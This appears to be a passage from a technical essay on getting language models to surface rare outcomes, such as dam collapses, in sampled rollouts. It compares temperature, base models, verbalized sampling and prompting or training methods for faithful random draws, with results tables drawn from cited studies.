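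This is good evidence that raising the temperature can get a tuned model to give correct answers it otherwise rarely gives. But an automatic test discards the broken programs, whereas someone has to recognise and discard the incoherent rollouts.

Since the best temperature is hard to know in advance, we can split the rollouts evenly among several. With five temperatures, the best one still gets a fifth of the rollouts, so the search needs at most five times as many as it would if we had known which temperature to use. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) takes this approach to reasoning problems, pooling 1,024 samples at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.2.

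It may also help to raise the temperature only for the part of a rollout that decides the outcome. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026), a planner proposes an approach to a programming problem and a solver writes the program. Raising the planner's temperature gave the largest and most consistent increase in the number of problems solved. For a dam, the model could write a short outline of events at a high temperature and then expand it at a normal one, so that few bad tokens get into the full account.

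Changing the prompt can add variety without making bad tokens more likely at each step. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) had models think in different languages before answering. At temperature 1, mixing languages produced about as much diversity as thinking in English at temperature 2. The comparison didn't measure coverage, so it doesn't show whether the additional answers included rare outcomes.

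Temperature also can't undo a change in which option is more likely. It never changes the ranking of tokens at a given step, so if tuning has made "held" more likely than "collapsed" where the base model had them the other way round, "collapsed" stays less likely at every temperature. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) suggests that training may have altered the distribution in this broader sense, not merely narrowed it. It tested two preference-tuned models that simulated survey respondents, with 10,000 answers at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. The spread of the simulated population barely changed. Temperatures above 1 might have had more effect, but the experiment did not include them.

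## Base models as the source of rollouts

If preference tuning makes rare outcomes rarer, the obvious remedy is to sample from the base model, as it was before tuning. Tuning can change which outcomes a model ranks highest, and raising the temperature can't reverse that. Sampling from the base model also avoids having to guess an exponent, and rewording the prompt affects a base model more than a tuned one. If the base model's probabilities match those in the dam example, a search needs 2,995 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one collapse, however heavily the developer later tuned the model.

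Sampling rollouts from a base model only helps if the model's distribution reflects how often outcomes occur in the world. Even at temperature 1, base models can be less varied than their training data, and that data is not a fair sample of what happens in the world. Most tests of this approach use human decisions, because researchers have many records of them.

### Predicting human decisions

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared how well 120 base models and tuned versions from the same developers predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. They gave each model the rules and history of the game and recorded the probabilities of the tokens for the possible decisions, such as "accept" and "reject". They counted the model whose probabilities correlated better with the actual decisions as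 the better predictor.

| Task | Human data | Base model better | Tuned model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over a sum of money | 1,788 decisions | 75 | 4 |
| Deciding whether to believe a seller | 3,180 decisions | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiating a price | 1,182 decisions | 25 | 1 |
| Two matrix games, ten rounds each | 3,900 decisions | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 10,050 decisions | 213 | 22 |
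| Matrix games with one round | about 93,000 decisions | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 1,001 problems | 28 | 62 |

The 235 comparisons in the multi-round games exclude pairs in which either model gave the decision tokens less than 80% of the probability or both models predicted poorly. With no exclusions, the base models still won 380 to 100.

The base models won by 9.7 to 1 when each model received its usual prompt format, which is plain text for a base model and a chat template for a tuned one. They still won by 5.0 to 1 when both received plain text, and by 5.3 to 1 when both received the chat template, which is unfamiliar to a base model. The difference in format therefore can't explain why the base models won, though it may account for part of the 9.7 to 1 ratio.

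The tuned models predicted people's choices better when there was no history to take into account. They were ahead in all 12 types of one-round game, by 4.1 to 1 overall, and in the lotteries by 2.2 to 1. They also won the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, but lost the later rounds by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves predictions toward how people should behave. In the one-round games, the tuned models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in those games were fairly close to it too. Over several rounds, people retaliate and bluff, and the base models predicted this better.

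Dam failures often have a similar history. For example, an operator may ignore a second warning because the first was a false alarm. This suggests that base models might be most useful for long rollouts, where they are also most likely to become incoherent.

### What these scores show about rare outcomes

Correlation is a poor test of whether a model keeps rare outcomes, because it doesn't change when all predictions are multiplied by the same number. A model that made every dam's probability of collapse ten times too low would have the same correlation with actual collapses as a model that got every probability right. The decisions in these games were also mostly choices between two or three ordinary options. The predictions were far from perfect, with correlations of at most about 0.45 in bargaining.

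A log-likelihood score is better in this respect because it penalises a model for giving a low probability to something that happened. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) used it in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* on records of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. The base model beat its tuned version in almost every comparison across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. But the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models kept improving.

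Even this score would change very little with the loss of a rare outcome. If a response has a real probability of 0.001 and a model assigns it 0.0001, the average penalty rises by only 0.0014, compared with an average penalty of 1.557 for the best model in the study.

Binz and colleagues also checked whether tuned models did worse only because their answers were less random. If that were the only change, the most likely answer would stay the same, and the tuned models would predict people's most common choices as accurately as the base models. They were less accurate, which suggests that tuning had also changed the ranking of answers.

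Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, explain why we should expect this. Let p_H(y) be the share of people who would give answer y. Under the tuning objective, the best possible model matches p_H only if the reward is

R(y) = β × ln(p_H(y)/p_ref(y)) + a constant

Raters would have to reward each answer for being too rare in the reference model, and they have no reason to do that. Yuan and colleagues trained models on answers written by people, either weighting all answers equally or favouring those with more votes. Favouring popular answers lowered the probability of human answers that the model had not seen. Favouring unpopular answers also lowered it, as did assigning the same unequal weights at random.

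### Random numbers, games and poems

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time. The base models also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. By a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were about ten or more times as far from uniform as the base models' answers.

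Asking for ten numbers at once made all the models' outputs look more uniform. At 70 billion parameters, three of the four tuned versions came closer to uniform than the base model. But the tuned models did so partly by avoiding repetition. Their most common result was a sequence with no repeated number, which random draws would produce 0.15% of the time. The base models' sequences usually contained three repetitions, as random ones do.

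In a game of hide-and-seek against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the 70-billion-parameter base model escaped in 75.5% of rounds, while the tuned versions escaped in 31% to 53%. A player choosing at random would escape in about 85%. The base model is therefore a better source of random draws than the tuned versions, though it still falls short of random choice.

West and Potts also held four small poetry contests. Human judges chose a base model's poem as the most original in all four, but never as the most pleasant. The judges' overall preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. This fits the suspicion that preference tuning removes unpleasant outcomes, though poetry contests are weak evidence about rollouts of events such as floods.

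### Very large numbers of samples

The advantage of a base model may appear only after many attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. It counted a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts was correct. The trained models solved more problems on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128.

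An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. The average success rate of a single attempt across the two problems rises from 16% to 45%. But in 256 attempts, the base model has a 99% chance of solving the hard problem at least once, while the trained model has only a 23% chance.

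Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Raising the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's helped only slightly.

Later studies dispute that this loss is inevitable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute it to excessive training on problems the model can already solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through their training data, success on a single attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems for which eight attempts had produced no correct answer, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult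 benchmarks.

Chen and colleagues also found that after ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but no longer solved a larger number of others. The base model might still be able to solve the problems it failed, since 256 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.2%.

Other replies also found gains at large k. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) improved success both on one attempt and within 256 attempts by adding a teacher's guidance on problems near the model's limit. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every k on a set of competition problems, though the paper warns that these comparisons are sensitive to the sampling settings. On questions of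 fact, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models were clearly ahead up to 64 attempts, but that their lead narrowed toward 256. Training had moved facts out of the low-probability tail, so they could turn up within a few samples.

Reinforcement learning can therefore make a rare answer common if it rewards that answer. In the Olmo 3 comparison, applying it directly to the base model kept 93% of the diversity. But ordinary post-training has no answer key for rewarding a sound account of an unlikely disaster. An account of a dam collapse is probably more like the correct answer to the hard problem in the example, which became less likely while training improved something else.

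### GPT-4-Base in a wargame

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments in which a strong base model could cause a simulated catastrophe. In each simulation, the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attacks. Each model played ten simulations of each of three scenarios. The table shows the share of each model's actions that were nuclear.

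| Model | No initial conflict | After an invasion | After a cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Base | 7.08% | 7.09% | 6.71% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.21% | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.20% | 0.18% | 0.14% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 2.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-4-Base took 20.4 nuclear actions per simulation and GPT-3.5 took 1.2, a 17-fold difference. As a share of all actions, the difference is 34-fold, because GPT-4-Base took only about half as many actions overall.

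Noise seems to explain GPT-4-Base's rate of nuclear actions better than coverage of a danger that tuning had hidden. The rate was almost the same whether the simulation began in peace or with an invasion, so the model's choices apparently depended little on the situation. It once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it." A player that picked among 27 actions at random would choose each one 3.7% of the time, and a nuclear action 7.4% of the time if two of them were nuclear.

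GPT-3.5's output included a more useful reason for one of its attacks, that a rival had acquired nuclear weapons and a first strike would remove the threat. An analyst could ask what might interrupt that chain of events. One example from each model proves little, but the comparison shows why the number of catastrophes a search finds is a poor measure of how useful the search was.

The zeros for GPT-4 are also weak evidence. With no nuclear action in 30 simulations, the probability that a simulation contains one could still be as high as 9.5%. Sampling used a top-p of 0.9, which may have excluded unlikely actions.

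The experiment provides little evidence about predicted consequences, since the models only chose actions and GPT-3.5 wrote the consequences in every simulation. GPT-4-Base was also at a disadvantage because its short context window left no room for the list of past actions, though Rivera and colleagues found that changes of this kind made no significant difference.

### How often people write about an event

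Rivera and colleagues suggest one reason why all their models tended to escalate. Scholars of international relations write much more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, so a model trained on their work may learn that escalation is normal. This hypothesis is untested. If correct, it would be an example of reporting bias, the difference between how often something happens and how often people write about it.

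Let qᵢ be the real probability of outcome i, and wᵢ the average number of accounts that people write for each case that ends that way. A base model that perfectly matched those accounts would give the outcome a probability of

qᵢwᵢ / Σ qⱼwⱼ

The next table applies this to the dam, with invented numbers of accounts.

| Outcome class | Real probability | Accounts per case | Base model's probability |
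|---|---|---|---|
| No notable effect | 0.90 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Costly repairs | 0.09 | 3 | 0.11 |
| Partial failure with evacuation | 0.009 | 30 | 0.11 |
| Collapse | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.41 |

A search with this model has a 95% chance of finding a collapse within six rollouts, so rare outcomes that people write about a lot are easy to find. But its estimate of risk is useless, because with the costs used earlier, the expected loss comes to $412 million instead of $1.27 million.

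Reporting bias can also hide an outcome. Suppose that in 1% of cases, water seeping from the neglected dam slowly ruins nearby farmland, and that people write about only one such case in a hundred. This outcome is ten times as common as a collapse, but the base model gives it a probability of about 0.00004, so finding it would take about 73,000 rollouts. Switching to a base model doesn't help here because the outcome was already underrepresented before any tuning.

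We could divide out the number of accounts per case if we knew it, but nobody knows it for most outcomes. A prompt that looks like a page from a public register of dams might give more realistic proportions than one that looks like the start of a news story, because newspapers mostly cover dams that fail, whereas the register has an entry for every dam.

### Keeping a base model on the scenario

The prompt for a base model has to look like a document whose natural continuation is a rollout. Small details of format can matter a lot. Shapira and colleagues ended their prompts with the start of a structured record in which the next token had to be a decision. When they replaced this with a looser ending such as "Answer:", the total probability of the decision tokens fell from about 90% to below 10%.

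A base model is much more likely to drift from the scenario in a long rollout. It may start a new article, switch to a reader's comment or continue as if the city had not halved its inspections. Generating these rollouts costs money, and they have to be separated from the usable ones.

A few examples in the prompt usually help a base model keep to a format, but it may also copy their content. In *BARE*, Zhu, Asawa and colleagues (2025) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama base model three examples in each prompt for training data. On one coding task, it repeated phrases from the examples so often that its output was less varied than the tuned model's. Three sample rollouts in which the dam survives could similarly make the model less likely to generate a collapse, and three in which it fails could make a collapse more likely.

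### Drafting with one model and refining with another

Zhu and colleagues proposed combining the two kinds of model. The base model writes many independent drafts, and a tuned model then rewrites each draft separately, keeping its idea but improving qualities such as realism and correctness.

The drafts were more varied in three of the four kinds of data tested. For messages from 20 online newsgroups, 500 samples from the base model covered 19 of the groups, while the tuned model covered only 12 or 14 (the paper gives both numbers). Each group supplies about 5% of the real messages, but a group that doesn't appear in 500 samples probably makes up less than 0.6% of the model's output. The tuned model missed these groups even though it was sampled at a higher temperature, which is one of the clearer signs that tuning can remove whole categories.

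Refining the drafts made them more useful as training data. A small model fine-tuned on mathematics problems from the tuned model alone scored 17.8% on GSM8K. It scored about 22% when trained on the base model's drafts instead, and 29.8% when trained on those drafts after the tuned model had refined them. These scores don't show whether refinement preserved the unusual drafts.

The instruction to improve realism is a risk for rare outcomes, because a tuned model may treat "unlikely" as "unrealistic". A quality test in the same study suggests this can happen. A judge model saw one generated text among three real ones and had to pick the worst. Random guessing would miss the generated text 75% of the time, but for some datasets the judge missed it much more often. Zhu and colleagues explain that the judge may have mistaken unusual real texts for generated ones.

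In the dam example, suppose one draft in a thousand ends in a collapse, but the refining model turns nine out of ten collapses into near misses. Only one finished rollout in 10,000 then contains a collapse, and the search needs about 30,000 drafts. It would need just as many with a tuned model that produced collapses a tenth as often as the base model, so using the base model no longer has an advantage.

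It would be safer to record the outcome class of every draft before and after refinement and compare the two. The tuned model could be instructed to correct the wording and point out physical impossibilities but leave the ending alone. Rejected drafts should also be kept so that a person can review the ones that end badly.

### Which base models are available

Strong tuned models are much easier to obtain than strong base models. Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of base and tuned models, all with downloadable weights, because they had no access to the base versions of closed models. The largest base models in the set were Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B, followed by two Llama models with 70 billion parameters. Newer base models, such as Olmo 3, Gemma 3 and Falcon-H1, had at most 34 billion.

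A developer that releases downloadable weights may publish only the tuned version. In May 2026, Binz and colleagues noted that the latest Qwen generations had no base models in the larger sizes, and Qwen2.5-72B was still the most human-like model in their tests. Rivera and colleagues used GPT-4-Base through research access from OpenAI, which an ordinary user can't count on. Someone running a search in late 2026 may therefore have to choose between a less capable base model and a tuned model with far more knowledge of dams.

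If no suitable base model exists, fine-tuning on text written by people may recover some of the diversity that preference tuning removed. Yuan and colleagues found that this restored both the average style and the variation of human answers better than prompting the model with a persona. For the dam, the training text could be inspection records and incident reports, chosen to include the many dams that had no incidents.

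## Asking the model to state a distribution

If a tuned model can estimate roughly how often dams fail but almost never writes a rollout in which one does, asking the model which outcomes are possible and how likely each one is may be better. This works with any hosted model, so it doesn't require finding a good base model. But there are several ways to ask, and the answers mean different things.

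| Request | Example | What repeating the request measures |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "What happens after the city halves its dam inspections?" | How often the model writes each outcome |
| A list | "Give five different outcomes." | Which outcomes get into its lists |
| A list with probabilities | "Give five different outcomes and the probability of each." | Which outcomes get into its lists, and the numbers beside them |
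| A draw from a stated distribution | "The dam collapses with probability 0.001 and holds with probability 0.999. Pick one at random." | How closely the model follows probabilities it has been given |

### How verbalized sampling works

Zhang and colleagues call the list with probabilities verbalized sampling. In their standard prompt, they ask for five answers, each with a numeric probability, and instruct the model to sample them at random from the full distribution. To collect N answers, a program sends N/k requests for k answers each, because quality drops if k is too large. The program keeps all the answers or picks one, either at random or in proportion to the written probabilities. In one variant, the model reasons before listing answers. In another, it adds further batches in the same conversation, where it can see its earlier answers.

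A third variant targets the tails of the distribution by requiring every answer to have a probability below some threshold, such as 0.10.

To explain why the method works, Zhang and colleagues start with an extreme case, in which tuning has left a model with only one possible response to each prompt. Such a model always tells the same joke when asked for one. If asked for a list of jokes, it always writes the same list, and picking from that list at random gives each joke an equal chance. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it always writes the same table, but picking according to the written probabilities can reproduce any distribution over the jokes, including the base model's. If each written probability is within ε of the base model's, so is each joke's chance of being picked.

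This argument proves that a table can hold the base model's distribution, but not that a tuned model will write that table. The table would also need a row for every possible answer, and a list of five answers about a dam doesn't have that. The error bound also barely constrains the probabilities of rare outcomes. With an ε of 0.01, the model could write anything from 0 to 0.011 for a collapse whose probability under the base model is 0.001.

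In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add the simpler explanation that asking for several answers puts less pressure on the model to give a single typical one.

### Why a plain list already helps

Asking the model for a list of different answers makes rare ones more likely to appear, even if the model writes no probabilities. Once the list contains "no notable effect", the next item has to be something else. Suppose the model fills the list by drawing from the four outcomes of the dam example without replacement. The table shows the chance that the list includes a collapse, first with the base model's probabilities and then with the squared ones.

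| Different outcomes requested | Base model | Squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.00012% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 0.012% |
| 3 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Squaring the probabilities makes a collapse 818 times less likely to appear in a single answer, but only about eight times less likely to appear in a list of three. After squaring, a 95% chance of seeing a collapse requires about 245 lists of three, compared with 2.45 million single answers.

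Real lists will help less than in this calculation, which assumes that the model has only four outcomes to choose from, one of which is a collapse. A model can also fill five lines with five kinds of repair, so the prompt should ask for outcomes that differ in their consequences, not just their details. The share of lists that mention a collapse does not estimate its probability, because that share depends on the length of the list.

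### Diversity in creative writing

Zhang and colleagues had several models write poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts per task and 30 responses per prompt from each model. Verbalized sampling made the responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by embedding distance, as asking for one response at a time.

The researchers also measured the diversity of poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 at several stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With single-answer prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, which is 23.8% of the base model's diversity. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed around 30% through both stages, and the model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity after DPO. A different prompt could therefore recover much of the diversity that seemed lost in tuning.

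Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4. It gave a better balance of diversity and quality than asking for a single answer or a plain list, and raising the temperature improved the balance further. Larger models benefited more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times as large for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as for their smaller versions.

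Diversity scores like these don't show whether the model has started producing a rare outcome again. Tests with a known set of answers are more useful for that.

### Coverage of known answers

In one such test, Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 correct answers each, such as "Name a US state". They collected 100 answers per question from each model, with 20 answers per request for the list methods. They measured coverage, which is the share of the correct answers that appeared at least once, and the KL divergence between the frequencies of the answers and their frequencies in RedPajama, a large collection of web text.

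The table compares these results with those of two other experiments from the same paper. In one, people rated how different pairs of texts were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). The other simulated donations to charity and was scored by the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real amounts.

| Measure | One answer | List | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
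| Rated diversity of poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Rated diversity of stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Rated diversity of jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Coverage of correct answers | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| KL divergence from web text | 14.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |
| Gap between simulated and real donations | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.25 |

Asking for probabilities did make a difference for poems and stories, where raters noticed little improvement from a plain list. For coverage, nearly all of the gain comes from the list format. Much of that gain is automatic, because a single list of 20 different states already covers 40% of all the states. The variant with several batches in one conversation had the highest coverage, at 71%. Accuracy was 96% for the lists and almost 100% for single answers.

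This test measures whether a model includes answers that everyone already knows. The fifty states are a closed set that many documents list in full, but no document lists everything that could happen if a city halved its dam inspections. High coverage of the states is therefore weak evidence that a model's list of consequences would include one nobody had foreseen.

Zhang and colleagues also used the states to test the written probabilities, asking for every state with its probability and averaging the numbers over ten trials. The KL divergence from the web-text frequencies was 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and 0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 0.44 for a plain list, which gives every state the same weight. The written probabilities therefore contained information about how often people write about each state. If used to estimate how often events happen, such probabilities would reflect reporting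 bias, which makes dam collapses look far more common than they are.

Another experiment used SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions with one correct answer each, and measured how often at least one of five answers was right. The rate was 43.0% for single-answer prompts and 44.8% for verbalized sampling. Verbalized sampling reached 48.5% when the model also reasoned first, but reasoning without a list already gave 47.3%. A set of answers can thus become more varied but hardly more likely to contain the particular answer that a search for a rare outcome needs.

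### Simulated donations

The donation experiment is closer to a rollout, because each conversation has many turns. In the original dataset, one person tries to persuade another to give part of a small payment to Save the Children. In 200 conversations, a model played the person being asked and GPT-4.1 played the persuader.

At each turn, the model wrote several possible replies with probabilities, and software picked one to continue the conversation. This brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one, though an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the human conversations came even closer, with a gap of 0.12. For individual conversations, the average error in the donation barely improved, from 0.65 with single replies to 0.63 with verbalized sampling.

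The smallest gap from prompting alone, 0.20, came from a version that ignored the written probabilities and picked among the replies at random. When software picked replies in proportion to the probabilities, the gap was 0.25. The versions also set the number of replies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the probabilities, but it provides no evidence that they made the simulation more realistic.

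The experiment can't show whether very unusual donations reappeared. If 0.1% of people did something the model never does, the gap would change by at most 0.001, and 200 conversations would probably not include such a person.

### A coin that should land on heads once in 200 flips

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested whether a model can follow a distribution stated in the prompt. One prompt described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 and tails with probability 0.995, and asked for the result of one flip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678, about 136 times the stated value.

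The prompt included the correct probability, so the error can't come from missing information about the coin. Changing the temperature can't correct it either, because heads would still come up at least as often as tails.

Across 100 targets from five families of distributions, the model's samples had a median error of 0.589. The error is the total variation distance from the target, minus the distance perfect sampling would give with the same number of draws. The best method without training chose the temperature separately for each target, using knowledge of the right answer, but this removed only 19% of the error. Verbalized sampling removed 12%, lowering the median error to 0.518. Larger untrained models sampled no better than the small one.

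Verbalized sampling did poorly here because the probabilities the model wrote were as wrong as its draws. The written lists had a median distance of 0.71 from their targets. In a separate test on five more familiar families, the same model correctly named the family and its parameters for 90% to 100% of the targets. A model can therefore recognise a distribution and still write the wrong probabilities for its outcomes. This is an unfavourable test of verbalized sampling because Zhang and colleagues found that smaller models benefit less from it, and most of the models they tested were far larger than the 1.5-billion-parameter model used here.

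Nothing in the way a model generates text forces the probability it states for an outcome to match how often that outcome appears in its samples. The stated probability is text, such as "0.005", while the sampled frequency depends on the probabilities of the tokens that decide the outcome. If a model writes that a dam collapses with probability 0.001, the collapse could appear in one in a million of its rollouts or in one in twenty.

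### Training a model to sample what it states

Arabi and colleagues reduced the mismatch with reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model gives 64 answers, and an answer x receives the reward

2 × (q(x) − f(x))

where q(x) is the target probability of x and f(x) is its share of the other 63 answers. If 43 of the 64 answers are heads, each of them scores 2 × (0.005 − 42/63) = −1.32, while each of the 21 tails scores 2 × (0.995 − 20/63) = 1.36. Training therefore makes tails more likely and heads less likely.

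After this training, the probability of heads in the example was 0.041, a large improvement but still eight times too high. A thousand flips would give about 41 heads instead of 5. On the 100 targets, whose families were not in the training data, the error fell by 36%, to 0.376.

The size of the reward mattered for rare outcomes. Arabi and colleagues also tried a version that used only the reward's sign, giving a fixed reward to outcomes that were too rare and a fixed penalty to those that were too frequent. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.001 looks too rare if it doesn't appear and too frequent if it appears even once. By their analysis, this version keeps raising the outcome's probability until it reaches about 0.011. On long-tailed distributions, the median distance from the target ended at 0.60 with the sign alone and at 0.10 with the full reward.

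Scoring the whole group by its distance from the target can be even worse, because it can favour a model that never produces rare outcomes. Suppose a common outcome has probability 0.9 and 64 rare ones share the remaining 0.1. In groups of 64 samples, a model that samples perfectly has an average distance of 0.1056 because of chance variation. A model that always produces the common outcome has a distance of exactly 0.1.

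The training also worked on opinion surveys and urns of coloured balls. When the test prompts left out the probabilities and the model had to infer them from context, the error still fell by 56% to 69%. Training of this kind can teach a model to draw faithfully from given probabilities. But it needs a target, and nobody has one for the consequences of halving dam inspections, so it can't teach the model how likely each consequence is.

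### Prompts that help a model make random choices

Some prompts improve random draws without training. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) describes a prompt that has the model write a random string and then use arithmetic on it to choose an answer. For example, the model might add up the numeric codes of the characters, divide the sum by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. A model that is bad at choosing "heads" or "tails" at random may be much better at writing an unpredictable string, and small biases in the characters tend to cancel out in the sum.

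Misaki and Akiba tested the prompt on a choice among nine options, one with a target probability of 0.36 and the others with 0.08 each. They measured how far the distribution of 100 choices diverged from the target, with zero meaning the two were identical. The prompt lowered the divergence from 0.138 to 0.018 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.261 to 0.011 for QwQ-32B. A pseudo-random number generator scored 0.014. Models below about 8 billion parameters may fail at the arithmetic, and some models take shortcuts, such as using only the first character.

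The rarest options in the experiments had a probability of about 0.008, in a test with 64 options. With 100 choices per run, each would appear less than once on average, so the results can't show whether any particular one had the right frequency.

The arithmetic may also produce rarer outcomes at the wrong rate. Suppose a model writes 20 random letters and digits, adds up their codes, and reports a collapse if the last three digits of the sum are 000. The sums cluster around 1,738 with a standard deviation of about 99, so a sum of 2,000 has a probability of about 0.00012, roughly an eighth of the intended 0.001. Multiplying each code by a different power of some base before adding, as the models often did for unequal probabilities, spreads the results more evenly but requires harder arithmetic.

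*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical method. A computer flips a fair coin and shows the model the result, and the model decides whether to keep it. For heads to have a probability p below one half among the kept results, the model should keep every tail and keep each head with probability p/(1 − p).

Over 101 coins, with probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, the summed error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 19.8 with direct flips to 6.1 when the model decided which results to keep. Even perfect sampling would have had an error of about 3.1, because each frequency came from only 100 flips. The improvement is surprising because deciding whether to keep a result is itself a random choice. When Xiao and colleagues read the model's reasoning in a simplified version of the task, they found that it often miscalculated the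 probability of keeping a result. Instructions that corrected this slightly increased the full method's error, to 7.4.

The method offers little help with very rare outcomes. When p is 0.001, the model has to keep heads about once in a thousand times, the same rare choice it would face without the method. Xiao and colleagues prove that rejection sampling that starts from a fair coin beats direct sampling if the bias in the model's choices is below p/(1 − p). This limit is about 0.43 when p is 0.3, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001.

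Anyone who already has a list of outcomes and probabilities can instead draw from it with an ordinary random number generator and ask the model to write a rollout that ends in the chosen outcome. Misaki and Akiba point out that a generator can't help with open-ended requests in the same way, because someone still has to turn the number into an answer. On a benchmark of such requests, their prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's number of distinct answers from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 8, while a higher temperature raised it to 5.6. But the model usually wrote a list of options and used the string to pick one, so it could not pick an outcome it had not listed.

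### What a stated tail probability would have to get right

Stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 0.1% happen about once in a thousand times. Checking this takes thousands of predictions with known results, because even with perfect calibration, it could easily turn out that none of a thousand such events happens. The cases must also resemble the decision at hand, so checking a claim about one dam would require records of many dams.

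The tests described so far don't show whether disasters that a model rates at 0.1% happen that often. The US states test compares written probabilities with web text, and in the coin test and similar ones, the prompt contains the correct answer.

It may be unclear what a stated probability refers to. A typical verbalized sampling prompt asks for the probability of the response, not of the event it describes. A value of 0.05 beside "the dam collapses" could mean that 5% of answers would say this, or that 5% of such dams collapse. Zhang and colleagues tried seven definitions, including a percentage, a measure of how typical the response is, and the negative log-likelihood of its tokens. No definition was consistently better than the others, and all of them increased diversity on poems. The method can therefore produce varied answers even if the numbers aren't meaningful, but anyone using them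 to estimate risk needs them to be meaningful.

### The dam example with five stated outcomes

A prompt about the dam should therefore ask how likely each event is within, say, ten years of the change. Suppose the model lists five outcomes with the invented probabilities in the second column.

| Outcome | Written by the model | Divided by the total | With 5% set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notable effect | 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.633 |
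| Costly repairs | 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.198 |
| Reservoir lowered as a precaution | 0.10 | 0.083 | 0.079 |
| Partial failure with evacuation | 0.04 | 0.033 | 0.032 |
| Collapse | 0.01 | 0.0083 | 0.0079 |
| Anything else | none | 0 | 0.05 |
| Total | 1.20 | 1 | 1 |

The written probabilities add up to 1.20, possibly because the outcomes overlap. A partial failure, for instance, also leads to costly repairs. In that case we should ask again and tell the model to assign each possible future to exactly one line, because rescaling would not remove the double counting. If the outcomes are already separate and the model is just bad at addition, dividing each number by the total is a reasonable correction.

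Dividing by the total gives everything that isn't on the list a probability of zero. The list leaves out the slow seepage that ruins nearby farmland, for example. To leave room for such outcomes, we can set aside a share u and rescale the rest:

pᵢ = (1 − u) × sᵢ / S

Here sᵢ is the number the model wrote for outcome i, and S is the sum of those numbers. If the model was asked to leave room for unlisted outcomes and its numbers add up to 0.95, then u is 0.05 and the listed outcomes keep their numbers. Otherwise, u has to be chosen by judgement.

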